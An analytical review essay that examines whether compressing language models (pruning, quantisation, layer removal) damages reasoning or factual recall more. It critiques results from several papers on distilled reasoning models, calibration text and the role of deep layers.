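*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write long solutions. The developer of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, distilled it by fine-tuning smaller Llama and Qwen models on its output. Zhang and colleagues compressed several of these distilled models and gave them four tests. AIME 2024 consists of mathematics problems. In FOLIO, the models had to judge whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, and in Temporal Sequences they had to use a timeline of a person's day to work out when that person could have been free. MuSiQue contains questions that require combining several facts, such as where the founder of a certain company was born, and the models had to recall those facts from memory.

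The table below shows the main results for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, averaged over three runs. The last column shows quantisation, which keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. With 3 bits, each weight can take only eight values, up to a scaling factor.

| Test | Intact | 50% of weights removed (SparseGPT) | All weights kept at 3 bits (GPTQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.6 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
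| FOLIO | 79.8 | 71.6 | 71.8 |
| Temporal Sequences | 99.9 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| MuSiQue (exact match) | 13.3 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of weights matters more for knowledge than for reasoning. The pruning results support this only if reasoning is measured by FOLIO and Temporal Sequences, where the prompt contains everything the model needs, much as in the open-book tasks. The pruned model lost 64% of its score on AIME and 50% on MuSiQue.

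The better evidence comes from raising the sparsity in steps, with one run per step. Between 30% and 40% sparsity, the MuSiQue score fell from 14 to 6, while AIME only fell from 63.3 to 56.7. At 50%, MuSiQue was still at 6 and AIME had dropped to 26.7. At 60% both were at zero, although the model still scored 65.0 on FOLIO and 95.6 on Temporal Sequences. In this model, factual recall failed first, and competition mathematics failed soon afterwards with a larger drop. But MuSiQue had only 100 questions here and AIME only 30, so the declines between 30% and 40% sparsity amount to eight MuSiQue questions and two AIME questions. The distilled Qwen-32B can't show which ability fails first, because even the intact model answered only 2.7% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, which left almost no room for a decline.

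The quantisation results also weaken the claim about weight count. Quantisation removes no weights, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it for knowledge-intensive tasks for that reason. Their advice holds fairly well at 4 bits, where this model scored 10.3 to 12.0 on MuSiQue. At 3 bits, its MuSiQue score fell slightly lower than under pruning, while its AIME score stayed twice as high. Knowledge evidently depends on how precisely the weights are stored as well as on how many there are. The two methods also damage the two abilities in different proportions, which hints at a dissociation, but their MuSiQue scores differ by only two questions in a hundred.

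Why does mathematics collapse so suddenly once it starts to go? A large part of the answer seems to be that pruned models stop finishing their solutions. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) sorts the outputs of pruned reasoning models into correct answers, wrong answers, and chains of thought that never end. For the distilled Qwen-1.5B on a set of harder MATH500 problems, the results were:

| Sparsity | Correct | Finished with a wrong answer | Never finished reasoning |
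|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 68% | 13% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% | 72% |

At 60% sparsity the model gave hardly more wrong answers than at 10%, but it mostly gave no answer. The pruned models were also more likely to fall into loops and to stay in them. Zhang and colleagues saw an extreme form of this in Qwen-32B at 70% to 80% sparsity, where the model repeated one sentence or a short passage until it ran out of tokens. A falling AIME score can therefore result from the model being unable to finish a long text, which is little evidence of whether it could still do the mathematics. MuSiQue answers are only a few words long, so they are less exposed to this problem, although these models also reason before giving them.

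### One matrix in the last layer

Zhang and colleagues also tried to locate reasoning. They had GPT-4o mark the passages in which a model backtracks, expresses uncertainty, tries out an example or brings in knowledge. For every weight matrix, they computed the average output direction associated with each kind of passage, then used gradients to estimate how strongly a shift in that direction would affect the model's predictions. The final layer's MLP up projection scored highest in the distilled Llama-8B and also stood out in the distilled Qwen-7B.

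To test this, they rounded only that one matrix, 0.7% of all the weights, to 3 bits. Average accuracy on AIME, FOLIO and Temporal Sequences fell from 65.2% to 48.9%, a loss of 16.3 percentage points. They did the same to four other matrices for comparison:

| Matrix rounded to 3 bits | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
| Up projection, last layer | 20.0 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 48.9 |
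| Gate projection, last layer | 33.3 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 54.2 |
| Value matrix, last layer | 43.3 | 68.0 | 79.6 | 63.6 |
| Up projection, second-to-last layer | 33.3 | 70.0 | 64.4 | 55.9 |
| Up projection, first layer | 6.7 | 64.5 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

A loss of 16 points from rounding 0.7% of the weights is large, and a claim of localisation needs the comparison with other matrices, but that comparison does not entirely support the claim. The first layer's up projection had the lowest importance score of all the up projections, yet rounding it lowered the AIME score more than any other change in the table. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to chance. They repeated the AIME test at 4 bits and 5 bits, and at 3 bits on Qwen-7B, and each time rounding the last layer's matrix did more harm than rounding the first layer's. At 5 bits, the scores were 26.7 for the last layer and 30.0 for the first, a difference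 of one problem.

In the repeat tests, rounding only the last up projection to 4 bits lowered AIME to 20.0, yet AIME stayed between 40.0 and 47.8 when Zhang and colleagues quantised the whole model to 4 bits with four established methods. The single-matrix test at 3 bits used plain rounding to the nearest value, whereas methods such as GPTQ use calibration text to limit the error. So the matrix seems to be sensitive to crude rounding, but a model can still perform well with a 4-bit version of it.

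I also expect damage to the last layer to disturb almost any task that involves writing. Men and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B suggested that the last MLP helps to pick the next token. The outputs here look consistent with that, since rounding the last up projection produced much more gibberish than rounding the first. The test also cannot separate reasoning from recall, because the intact 8B model gets none of the MuSiQue questions exactly right.

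The importance scores do show an effect of training, since the pattern looks quite different in the original Llama-3.1-8B, before distillation. In that model, the last up projection isn't among the top three matrices in its own layer, even for the behaviour where one matrix clearly stands out. If this matrix matters for writing R1-style solutions, it came to matter through fine-tuning.

### How much of the damage comes from the calibration text?

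SparseGPT and Wanda are usually calibrated on ordinary web pages. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, suspected that this was a poor choice for reasoning models. The prompt for such a model may be a few dozen tokens long and the chain of thought several thousand. Nearly all the vectors that pass through the model's matrices therefore come from text it wrote itself, in a style that is rare on the web.

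They pruned the same models with the same algorithm, SparseGPT, and changed only the calibration text. They used a million tokens of web pages (from a collection called C4), of mathematics or programming problems without solutions, or of the same problems followed by up to 8,192 tokens of the intact model's own reasoning. At 50% sparsity, the scores were:

| Model and test | Intact | Web pages | Problems only | Problems and the model's own reasoning |
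|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH500 | 83.2 | 35.6 | 49.6 | 66.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, MATH500 | 95.4 | 81.8 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 63.3 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 60.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 28.3 |

Every pruned model in a table row has lost the same number of weights. Qwen3-8B lost 60 points on AIME when calibrated on web pages but only 13 when calibrated on its own reasoning, so more than three quarters of the 60-point loss came from the choice of calibration text. The AIME figures have standard errors of up to 9 points because the test has only 30 problems, but MATH500 shows the same pattern with standard errors of about 2 points or less. Heavy pruning also made Qwen-7B slower because its answers rambled.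 The intact model finished MATH500 in 23 minutes, the version calibrated on web pages took 135, and the version calibrated on its own reasoning took 35.

To see where the improvement came from, Lucas and colleagues fed the intact and pruned models identical solutions to problems outside the calibration set and compared their final hidden vectors token by token. Calibrating on reasoning as well as problems gave smaller errors through most of the solution, which contains nearly all the tokens, although calibrating on problems alone gave slightly smaller errors within the prompt.

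SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights, so better calibration text could help in two ways: by sparing the right weights or by improving the repairs. The experiments with Wanda, which makes no repairs, help to tell these apart. On MATH500, Qwen3-1.7B scores 90.6 when intact. At 40% sparsity, it scored:

| Method | Web pages | Problems only | Problems and the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
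| Wanda | 35.0 | 70.6 | 74.6 |
| SparseGPT | 34.6 | 76.4 | 85.8 |

With Wanda, the 40-point gain between the first and last columns can only come from keeping different weights. Some weights therefore matter much more than others for mathematics, and the number of weights kept is a poor guide to what the model can still do. Mathematical ability is localised in this sense, but the weights it depends on are very scattered. Both methods remove the same share of every matrix, so the important weights need not lie in any particular layer or module.

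Lucas and colleagues didn't test recall, so their results don't show whether these weights serve mathematics more than recall. If calibrating on solutions preserved a model's mathematics but made it recall fewer facts, the two abilities would presumably depend on partly different weights. If it preserved both, the first calibration text was probably just bad. According to Lucas and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues used the standard web-text calibration, so the drop from 65.6 to 23.3 on AIME probably overstates how far the score must fall when half the weights are removed. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of OPT models of different sizes, because training a smaller model involves no calibration.

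Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLMs to LRMs*, found an even larger effect when they removed whole structures instead of single weights. One of their methods, SliceGPT, finds the directions of the residual stream that vary least on the calibration text and cuts them out of every layer. They used it to remove 20% of an instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the model briefly to repair it. The intact model scored 77.5 on HumanEval+, which tests whether a model can write working Python functions.

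| Calibration text | Fine-tuning data | HumanEval+ | Average of seven multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | General instructions (Alpaca) | 3.6 | 67.2 |
| Web pages | The model's own training data | 19.9 | 66.3 |
| The model's own training data | General instructions (Alpaca) | 69.7 | 67.9 |
| The model's own training data | The model's own training data | 69.6 | 66.6 |

In the first row, the model has lost its ability to program but kept nearly all of its common sense and reading comprehension, which looks like a clean dissociation. In the third row, the model, method, amount removed and repair are the same, but the dissociation has almost disappeared. A researcher who ran only the first experiment might well have concluded that the deleted directions were where the model writes code. Methods that delete whole layers are much less prone to this mistake. In the same study,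 changing the calibration text hardly affected how Block Influence ranked the layers, and the same layers were deleted.

After addressing the calibration problem, Ding and colleagues compared two models built on Llama-3.1-8B. One follows instructions, and the other, which they trained themselves, writes long chains of thought. They pruned and repaired each model using its own training data. After a 20% cut in width, which narrows the layers but keeps their number the same, the instruction model lost an average of 22% of its score on tests that require a written answer, and the reasoning model lost 50% on reasoning tests. Each model took only its own set of tests, so the comparison changes both the model and the task and can't show that reasoning is the more fragile ability. The reasoning average also depends heavily on tests that the intact model could barely do. It solved 6 of the 30 AIME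 problems before pruning and 1 after. On MATH500, where it started at 71.8, it still scored 60.0 after pruning with SliceGPT.

Comparing two tests within the instruction model is more useful. PopQA measures recall of facts, and HumanEval measures the ability to write working code. SliceGPT reduced the PopQA score from 29.4 to 10.8 and the HumanEval score from 84.2 to 74.7. PopQA lost the larger share of its score under seven of the nine methods that Ding and colleagues tried at this level. HumanEval is more lenient, since the model gets ten attempts at each function, but the result agrees with the pattern in the older models and persisted after careful calibration and retraining.

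### Attention weights and MLP weights

If some weights matter much more to long solutions than others, they might be concentrated in one type of module. Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*, tested this on Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with 40 layers. They removed about 1.5 billion weights in each of several ways:

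| What they removed | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention modules | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Parts of attention modules | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Whole MLPs | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Parts of both, with a quarter of the cut in attention | 43.3 | 53.2 |
| Parts of MLPs | 62.2 | 55.4 |

The intact model scored 72.2 on AIME and 62.3 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

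Attention looks indispensable here, but it lost a much larger share of its weights than the MLPs did. Qwen3-14B has about 2.5 billion weights in its attention modules and 10.7 billion in its MLPs, so removing 1.5 billion takes away about 60% of the attention weights but only 14% of the MLP weights. The damage was also general. Blind guessing on GPQA would give 25%, so a model that scores 1.3% is mostly failing to produce an answer at all. The experiment can't show that attention carries reasoning in particular, because the model lost its other abilities too. The fourth row is better evidence. Only a quarter of that cut came from attention, about 15% of the attention weights, and the model scored 19 points lower on AIME than when only the MLPs were trimmed, but just 2 points lower on GPQA.

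Lim and colleagues built a pruning method, LayerTrim, on this result. It works as follows.

1. Run 24 of the intact model's own AIME 2024 solutions through the model, using at most the first 2,048 generated tokens of each.
2. Rank the layers by Block Influence and pick those that change the residual stream least.
3. In the MLP of each chosen layer, score every feature, which is one entry of the expanded vector inside the MLP.
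4. Delete the lowest-scoring features, and leave all attention modules and all other MLPs as they are.

The score of feature $j$ is

$$s_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_j^2\big]\,\lVert w_j\rVert_2^2$$

where $\phi_j$ is the feature's value and $w_j$ is the column of the down matrix that carries it back into the residual stream. This is closely related to Wanda. Squaring the Wanda scores of all the weights in that column and adding them up gives the same quantity, apart from a constant. In Qwen3-14B the method keeps 38% of the features in each chosen MLP, and these account for about 89% of the total score. There is no retraining and no adjustment of the surviving weights.

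The ability that LayerTrim damaged most depended on the model. A cut equal to 9 of the 40 layers lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 72.2 to 56.7 on AIME 2025, from 62.3 to 42.8 on GPQA-Diamond and from 93.5 to 88.0 on HumanEval. The largest drop was on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, as one would expect if MLPs store facts and those questions need more of them. But Mistral's Magistral-Small lost more on mathematics, falling from 56.7 to 18.9 on AIME 2025 and from 62.3 to 44.3 on GPQA-Diamond. The calibration text was mathematics in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

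Lim and colleagues also examined what was left of the arithmetic. They extracted the numerical equations from the solutions that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote for AIME 2026 and checked each one. After a cut equal to 7 of its 40 layers, the results were:

| Pruning method | Equations that were correct | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 67.8% |
| LayerTrim | 94.8% | 60.0% |
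| RESP | 94.1% | 50.0% |
| FLAP | 83.8% | 27.8% |
| CoCurve | 73.6% | 3.3% |

After CoCurve pruned its attention and MLPs together, the model still got nearly three quarters of its equations right but solved almost no problems. A modest rise in errors per step can make long solutions fail, so this result can be explained without a separate faculty for combining steps. A model that scores near zero on AIME may still do much of its arithmetic correctly.

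The two MLP cuts in Qwen3-14B may be the most informative comparison for localisation. Both removed about 1.5 billion weights from the same type of module. Deleting whole MLPs, about six of the 40, reduced the AIME score to zero, while trimming parts of MLPs left it at 62.2. The effect of removing an MLP weight on mathematics therefore depends heavily on whether the rest of its module remains. Removing whole layers did no better. With 7 layers removed, all three models that Lim and colleagues tested scored zero on both AIME exams under each of the three layer-removal methods.

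## Do the deeper layers carry reasoning?

Deleting whole layers quickly ruins a transformer's performance on mathematics, and a popular explanation is that transformers reason in their deep layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) observes that earlier studies mostly accepted this explanation without examining how the pruned models fail. An influential early version of the claim rests on a comparison of three tests in one model, Llama-2-70B.

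Gromov and colleagues deleted runs of layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, choosing each run by angular distance, and then trained the models briefly on web text to repair the join. As they removed more layers, MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed about 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. A simpler method, deleting the deepest layers except the last, worked about as well with the additional training, but without it the method failed almost as soon as they began removing layers.

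The repaired models' loss on web text rose slowly and steadily with every cut, without a jump where MMLU collapsed, so the cuts were doing damage even before MMLU scores fell. Gromov and colleagues therefore looked for abilities that decline as gradually as the loss rises. They considered that deep layers might serve complicated computations such as reasoning, or might be needed whenever a model has to write many tokens before answering. In Llama-2-70B, GSM8K scores fell as soon as any layers were removed. So did HellaSwag scores, although HellaSwag requires no writing. MMLU scores with a written chain of thought stayed flat for a long stretch, much like ordinary MMLU scores. Gromov and colleagues took these results as initial evidence that shallow layers store knowledge and deep layers are important for reasoning.

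HellaSwag is an odd test of reasoning because its score depends on the probabilities the model gives to whole stretches of text. That is close to ordinary next-token prediction, which also got worse from the first cut. A model that has become slightly worse at predicting text could lose points on HellaSwag without having lost any ability to reason.

The chain-of-thought result is weak for a different reason. The intact model scored about 69% on MMLU when it answered directly, but only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The written steps evidently weren't helping, so the score could stay the same even if pruning made them worse. The test therefore does little to rule out the idea that deep layers matter for long answers.

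These cuts also don't establish the other half of the claim, that shallow layers store the knowledge. After the repair, the remaining layers were sufficient for MMLU, but the deleted layers might have held the same knowledge. The paper's abstract makes a weaker claim than its discussion: either the shallow layers are critical for storing knowledge or current training fails to make proper use of the deep ones.

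### The same layers under two scoring methods

Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time, mostly from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested a wider range of tasks. Their MMLU experiment showed that the scoring method alone can change which layers look important, but in most of their other comparisons they changed both the task and the scoring method.

On HellaSwag, removing an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, while removing a middle or late layer made almost no difference and occasionally helped. On key-value retrieval, in which the model has to return the value that belongs to a given key, accuracy fell by up to 80 points when one of the first few layers was missing and stayed nearly perfect otherwise. On GSM8K, however, the sensitive layers included 6, 23 and 35, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Song and colleagues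 conclude that knowledge and retrieval sit in shallow parts of the network, whereas reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers.

But they scored HellaSwag and key-value retrieval by likelihood and GSM8K by generation. Their MMLU and MathQA results help to separate the two factors:

| Questions | Scored by likelihood | Scored on written answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Losses mainly from the earliest layers | Substantial losses from middle and deep layers too |
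| Mathematics | MathQA: losses of up to 8 points, from early and middle layers | GSM8K: losses of more than 50 points, from layers at several depths |

Changing the scoring method makes the deep layers look important even when the questions stay the same. With likelihood scoring, switching to mathematics questions extends the losses only as far as the middle layers. This comparison is imperfect because a model that picks an answer to MathQA without writing anything may be doing little reasoning, and its score may have had little room to fall. Still, the results give no reason to think that the deep layers carry out reasoning rather than that they are needed for writing.

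As with MathQA, papers label HellaSwag differently. Gromov and colleagues called it a reasoning task and found it sensitive to deep cuts, while Song and colleagues called it a knowledge task and found it insensitive to them. The experiments used different models and removed different amounts, so both measurements may well be right, but they can't both support the same division of labour between shallow and deep layers.

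Removing early layers lowers performance on HellaSwag, retrieval and GSM8K, presumably because every later layer depends on their output, so it does not isolate knowledge either. A double dissociation would require an early cut that impairs recall but spares reasoning, and neither paper reports one.

Another result in Song and colleagues' paper counts against the view that knowledge is stored in the shallow layers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B science questions from OpenBookQA with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. The evidence reduced the harm from removing layers, most of all for the middle and deep layers. This suggests that those layers contribute to recall, since supplying the facts shouldn't otherwise have made removing the layers less damaging.

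### A few heads in the last layer

Song and colleagues also looked for reasoning in individual attention heads. They removed the 32 heads of layer 35 in Qwen3-8B one at a time and retested the model on GSM8K. A few removals lowered the score by about 60 points each, and most lowered it little or not at all. Qwen3-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Heads in the same group had similar effects when removed.

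An effect of 60 points from a single head is remarkably large. It shows that the model needs those heads to solve GSM8K problems in the usual way, but not that they are "reasoning heads", as Song and colleagues call them. Layer 35 is the last layer (the count starts at 0), so whatever one of its heads adds to the residual stream can pass through only that layer's MLP and the final output step. No later layer can build on it within the same pass, and it can influence later tokens only through the token that the model writes. Such a head might copy a number from earlier in the solution or help to keep the text in the right format.

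The head experiment used only GSM8K. Removing these heads during a task that requires writing but no mathematics would help show whether they are specific to reasoning. By contrast, Men and colleagues found that zeroing the last layer's whole attention module in Llama-2-7B hardly changed perplexity. The role of last-layer heads may therefore differ considerably between models, or perplexity may be a poor way to detect it.

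### Does distillation spread reasoning over the layers?

The same paper claims that distillation from DeepSeek-R1 spreads reasoning more evenly over depth. Song and colleagues tested this by comparing Llama-3.1-8B with its distilled version on GSM8K, again removing one layer at a time. The distilled model started from a higher score and held up slightly better when a deep layer was removed. But in both models, the largest losses, of 60 points or more, came from removing shallow and middle layers. In discussing these results, they write that reasoning depends mainly on representations formed at shallow to middle depth, and that the deeper layers stabilise the result. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which says that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers.

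They then moved parts between the two models. Replacing a single layer's output projection in the distilled model with the original one lowered accuracy by up to 6 points in the early and middle layers, but by very little in the later ones. When they made the replacements cumulatively, the first few lowered accuracy by up to 40 points, after which the score drifted towards that of the original Llama. The benefit of distillation therefore seems to depend mostly on the first half or so of the network. Because the cumulative replacements began with the shallow layers, that test somewhat exaggerates this dependence if the early mismatch between the two models' parts itself lowers accuracy.

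The head experiments add little. In the distilled Llama, the most damaging removal of a single head lowers accuracy by about 3 points in layer 12, 1.5 in layer 18 and 0.8 in layer 30. The last drop, about eight problems in a thousand, could easily be noise. These drops are far smaller than the 60 points in Qwen3-8B, but they don't establish that distillation spread reasoning across more heads, because the two models come from different families and the paper reports no matching head removals for the original Llama. The evidence supports only the claim that the distilled model is better at GSM8K than the original and loses slightly less accuracy when a late layer is removed.

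### Are the deep layers simply underused?

A rival explanation says that late layers do less than they could because of the way models are built and trained. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for what these layers do in Llama-3.1-70B, mostly on ten GSM8K problems. They skipped one layer, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ changed:

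$$\frac{\big\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\big\rVert_2}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert_2}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream in the intact model, and $\bar h$ is the stream when a layer is skipped. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed the contributions of later layers, but skipping one in the second half changed them much less, so the late layers depend little on one another.

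In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the token currently being predicted. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. Its predictions start to converge on the model's final prediction from around the middle of the network, which fits these results. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token.

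This account explains much of the pattern in Llama-2-70B without requiring the deep layers to carry out the steps of an argument. If late layers make small corrections to token probabilities, removing some of them should raise the loss steadily and lower HellaSwag scores. It should also lower GSM8K scores, because small errors add up over a long solution. MMLU scores can hold up until the damage is severe, because the model needs only a rough preference for one option.

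Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trace the weakness of late layers to pre-norm design. (Four of the paper's six authors also worked on the layer-removal study by Song and colleagues.) If $x$ is a module's input and $y$ the stream after its addition, then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)}{\partial x}$$

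where LN is the normalisation and $f$ the attention module or MLP. As the stream grows with depth, the normalisation shrinks any change in it more and more, so the second term fades and the derivative approaches the identity matrix $I$. Sun, Song and colleagues interpret this as a layer that does almost nothing. Strictly, it means that the layer's addition hardly responds to small changes in its input, and such an addition can still be useful. That reading agrees better with the finding that late layers are largely independent of each other but still matter for the current token.

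Their best evidence is a pair of small models that they trained from scratch, each with 130 million parameters. The models differed only in the position of the normalisation. In the pre-norm model, they could remove almost any layer after the first with negligible loss on an easy science test. In the post-norm model, the early layers were expendable and the deep ones were critical. The depth at which a model is vulnerable can thus be reversed by a design choice that has nothing to do with reasoning. (Post-norm isn't an easy cure, because their larger post-norm models failed to train properly.)

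The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. In a model of the same small size, this held the variance of the last layer's output at about 25, compared with up to 175 without it, and removing deep layers reduced performance more. It also lowered the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter model from 17.02 to 15.71.

The evidence that late layers contribute little is weaker for large models. Sun, Song and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen3, Llama-2 and DeepSeek models and measured the harm on MMLU, but likelihood scores on that benchmark later turned out to hide the contribution of deep layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that many late layers can also be skipped in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences rather than text, with only minor effects on later computations.

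### Do layers build on one another?

If each layer made its own correction to the residual stream regardless of the others, no amount of depth would produce a chain of inference. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure how far this is from the truth. For two layers $i$ and $j$, with $g$ for what a layer adds to the stream, the part that exists only because both are present is

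$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

For two layers $i$ and $j$, the measure is the difference between what layer $j$ adds after layer $i$ has acted and what it would add if layer $i$ were missing. For three or more layers, the measure is what remains after subtracting everything that smaller groups of the layers can explain. The size of this remainder is then compared with what the last layer in the group actually adds.

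Training increased this joint computation in all seven models tested, which had 410 million to 7 billion parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, the ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs of neighbouring layers and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. Subtracting the joint part from the stream always raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. So the layers of a trained transformer do more than make separate corrections to the stream.

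The location of the joint computation varies between models. In Pythia-6.9B, it was strongest among early layers. Removing the four neighbouring layers with the highest scores, 3 to 6, raised perplexity from 19.3 to 8,146, while removing the four with the lowest scores, 22 to 25, raised it only to 39.7. The underuse account predicts this pattern. In Amber-7B, layers 27 to 30 scored highest and layers 3 to 6 lowest, but removing either group did similar damage, raising perplexity from 11.0 to 44.9 and 40.7 respectively. Kim and Lim used only Wikipedia text, so these joint computations may have nothing to do with reasoning. But the Amber result suggests that the claim "the late layers only refine" may not hold for all transformers.

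### Do harder problems use more layers?

A model that carries out successive steps of reasoning in successive layers should need more of its depth when a problem has more steps. Csordás and colleagues summarised the depth at which a model works in a single number,

$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

where $e_l$ is the effect that skipping layer $l$ has on later tokens. The score is the average position of the layers, weighted by their influence. It did not rise with the difficulty of problems from MATH, nor with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. Each difficulty level had 20 examples.

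*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the comparison to reasoning models. One of its measures finds the layer where updates to the residual stream switch from mostly erasing its contents to mostly strengthening them. On GSM8K, this happened at layer 30 of 48 both in Qwen2.5-14B and in the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the 32B models, which have 64 layers, it happened at layer 46 before distillation and layer 42 after it. Harder tests made no consistent difference. These results are further evidence, from models other than the distilled Llama, against the idea that distillation pushes reasoning into new layers. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models improve by writing longer solutions rather than by deeper computation per token. Their measures are unstable, however. One of them put the effective depth of the distilled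 1.5B model at layer 20 for HellaSwag and layer 1 for GSM8K.

Averages over long solutions could hide the relevant computation, since most tokens in a solution are easy to predict. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* by using short family stories. For example, a story states that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's". Longer stories require the model to combine up to ten relations, but the answer is always one token, so the model must combine them without writing out intermediate steps.

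In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed no difference between easy and hard stories. In several larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answers began to appear several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. A second method, which replaced internal vectors with those from a slightly different story, showed that models generally used more layers to move information between tokens when the chain was longer. Curth and colleagues call the evidence for pretrained models limited, but it contradicts the flat results from averaged solutions.

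In almost all the models, family words became less probable again in the very last layers. Phi-4-reasoning was an extreme case. On ten-step stories, its intermediate layers gave the right answer up to 50% of the time, but its final layer did so only 10% of the time and often gave a blank line made of underscores instead. The researchers suspect that the model needed a different prompt format. Deleting late layers could therefore damage how a model selects its output without affecting the inference itself.

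When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, the link between difficulty and depth became clearer. Answers to harder stories emerged in later layers, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general ability to produce language and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers trained only small additions to the attention matrices, the models kept their language ability and coped with longer stories, but their answers emerged at about the same depth regardless of difficulty. An ordinary language model may therefore have few layers to spare for long inferences, because it needs many of them for other work.

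The study did not delete any layers. Deleting layers and testing the model on these same stories would be a much better test of the original claim than GSM8K, because the number of reasoning steps could vary while the answer length and scoring stayed fixed.

### What if training makes the late layers necessary?

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, come closest to deciding between the two explanations experimentally. They changed how much a model uses its late layers and then checked which abilities improved. Their grown models begin training with few layers. At intervals, the procedure copies four layers from the middle of the network, inserts the copies there, and continues training until the model reaches full depth. An existing method, MIDAS, copies a fixed block, while their variant, LIDAS, copies the layers around the exact middle.

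One experiment compared an ordinary model with grown models, all with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers and trained on 400 billion tokens. The ordinary model reached its final accuracy on a variable-tracking task by layer 18, whereas the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt the grown models more. All the models were about equally good at predicting text.

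| Training method | Use of late layers | Factual recall | Maths word problems | Synthetic reasoning tasks | Maths word problems after extra maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 18.6 | 13.8 | 34.8 | 23.3 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | Lower | 18.6 | 11.0 | 44.4 | 17.8 |
| MIDAS | Higher | 18.5 | 16.1 | 40.9 | 24.0 |
| LIDAS | Higher | 19.1 | 18.6 | 47.3 | 24.6 |

The comparison between ordinary and grown models partly supports both explanations. Ordinary training leaves late layers underused, since grown models with the same architecture make better use of them. Their advantage is also much larger on reasoning than on recall, as one would expect if extra depth mainly helps with computations that take several steps.

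In these runs, LayerNorm Scaling lowered the use of late layers but raised the score on synthetic reasoning tasks by almost 10 points, more than MIDAS did. A model can evidently get better at such tasks without using its late layers more. Sun, Song and colleagues had found that LayerNorm Scaling increased the use of late layers, perhaps because their longest training runs used only 20 billion tokens. On word problems, LIDAS's lead over the ordinary model shrank from 4.8 points to 1.3 after extra training on mathematical text. Growing a model by copying layers also encourages it to repeat similar computations, and Kapl and colleagues found such repeating blocks in the middle of their networks. This repetition may help reasoning as much as the greater use of depth does, and the experiment changes both at once.

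## Does mathematics depend on a few critical layers?

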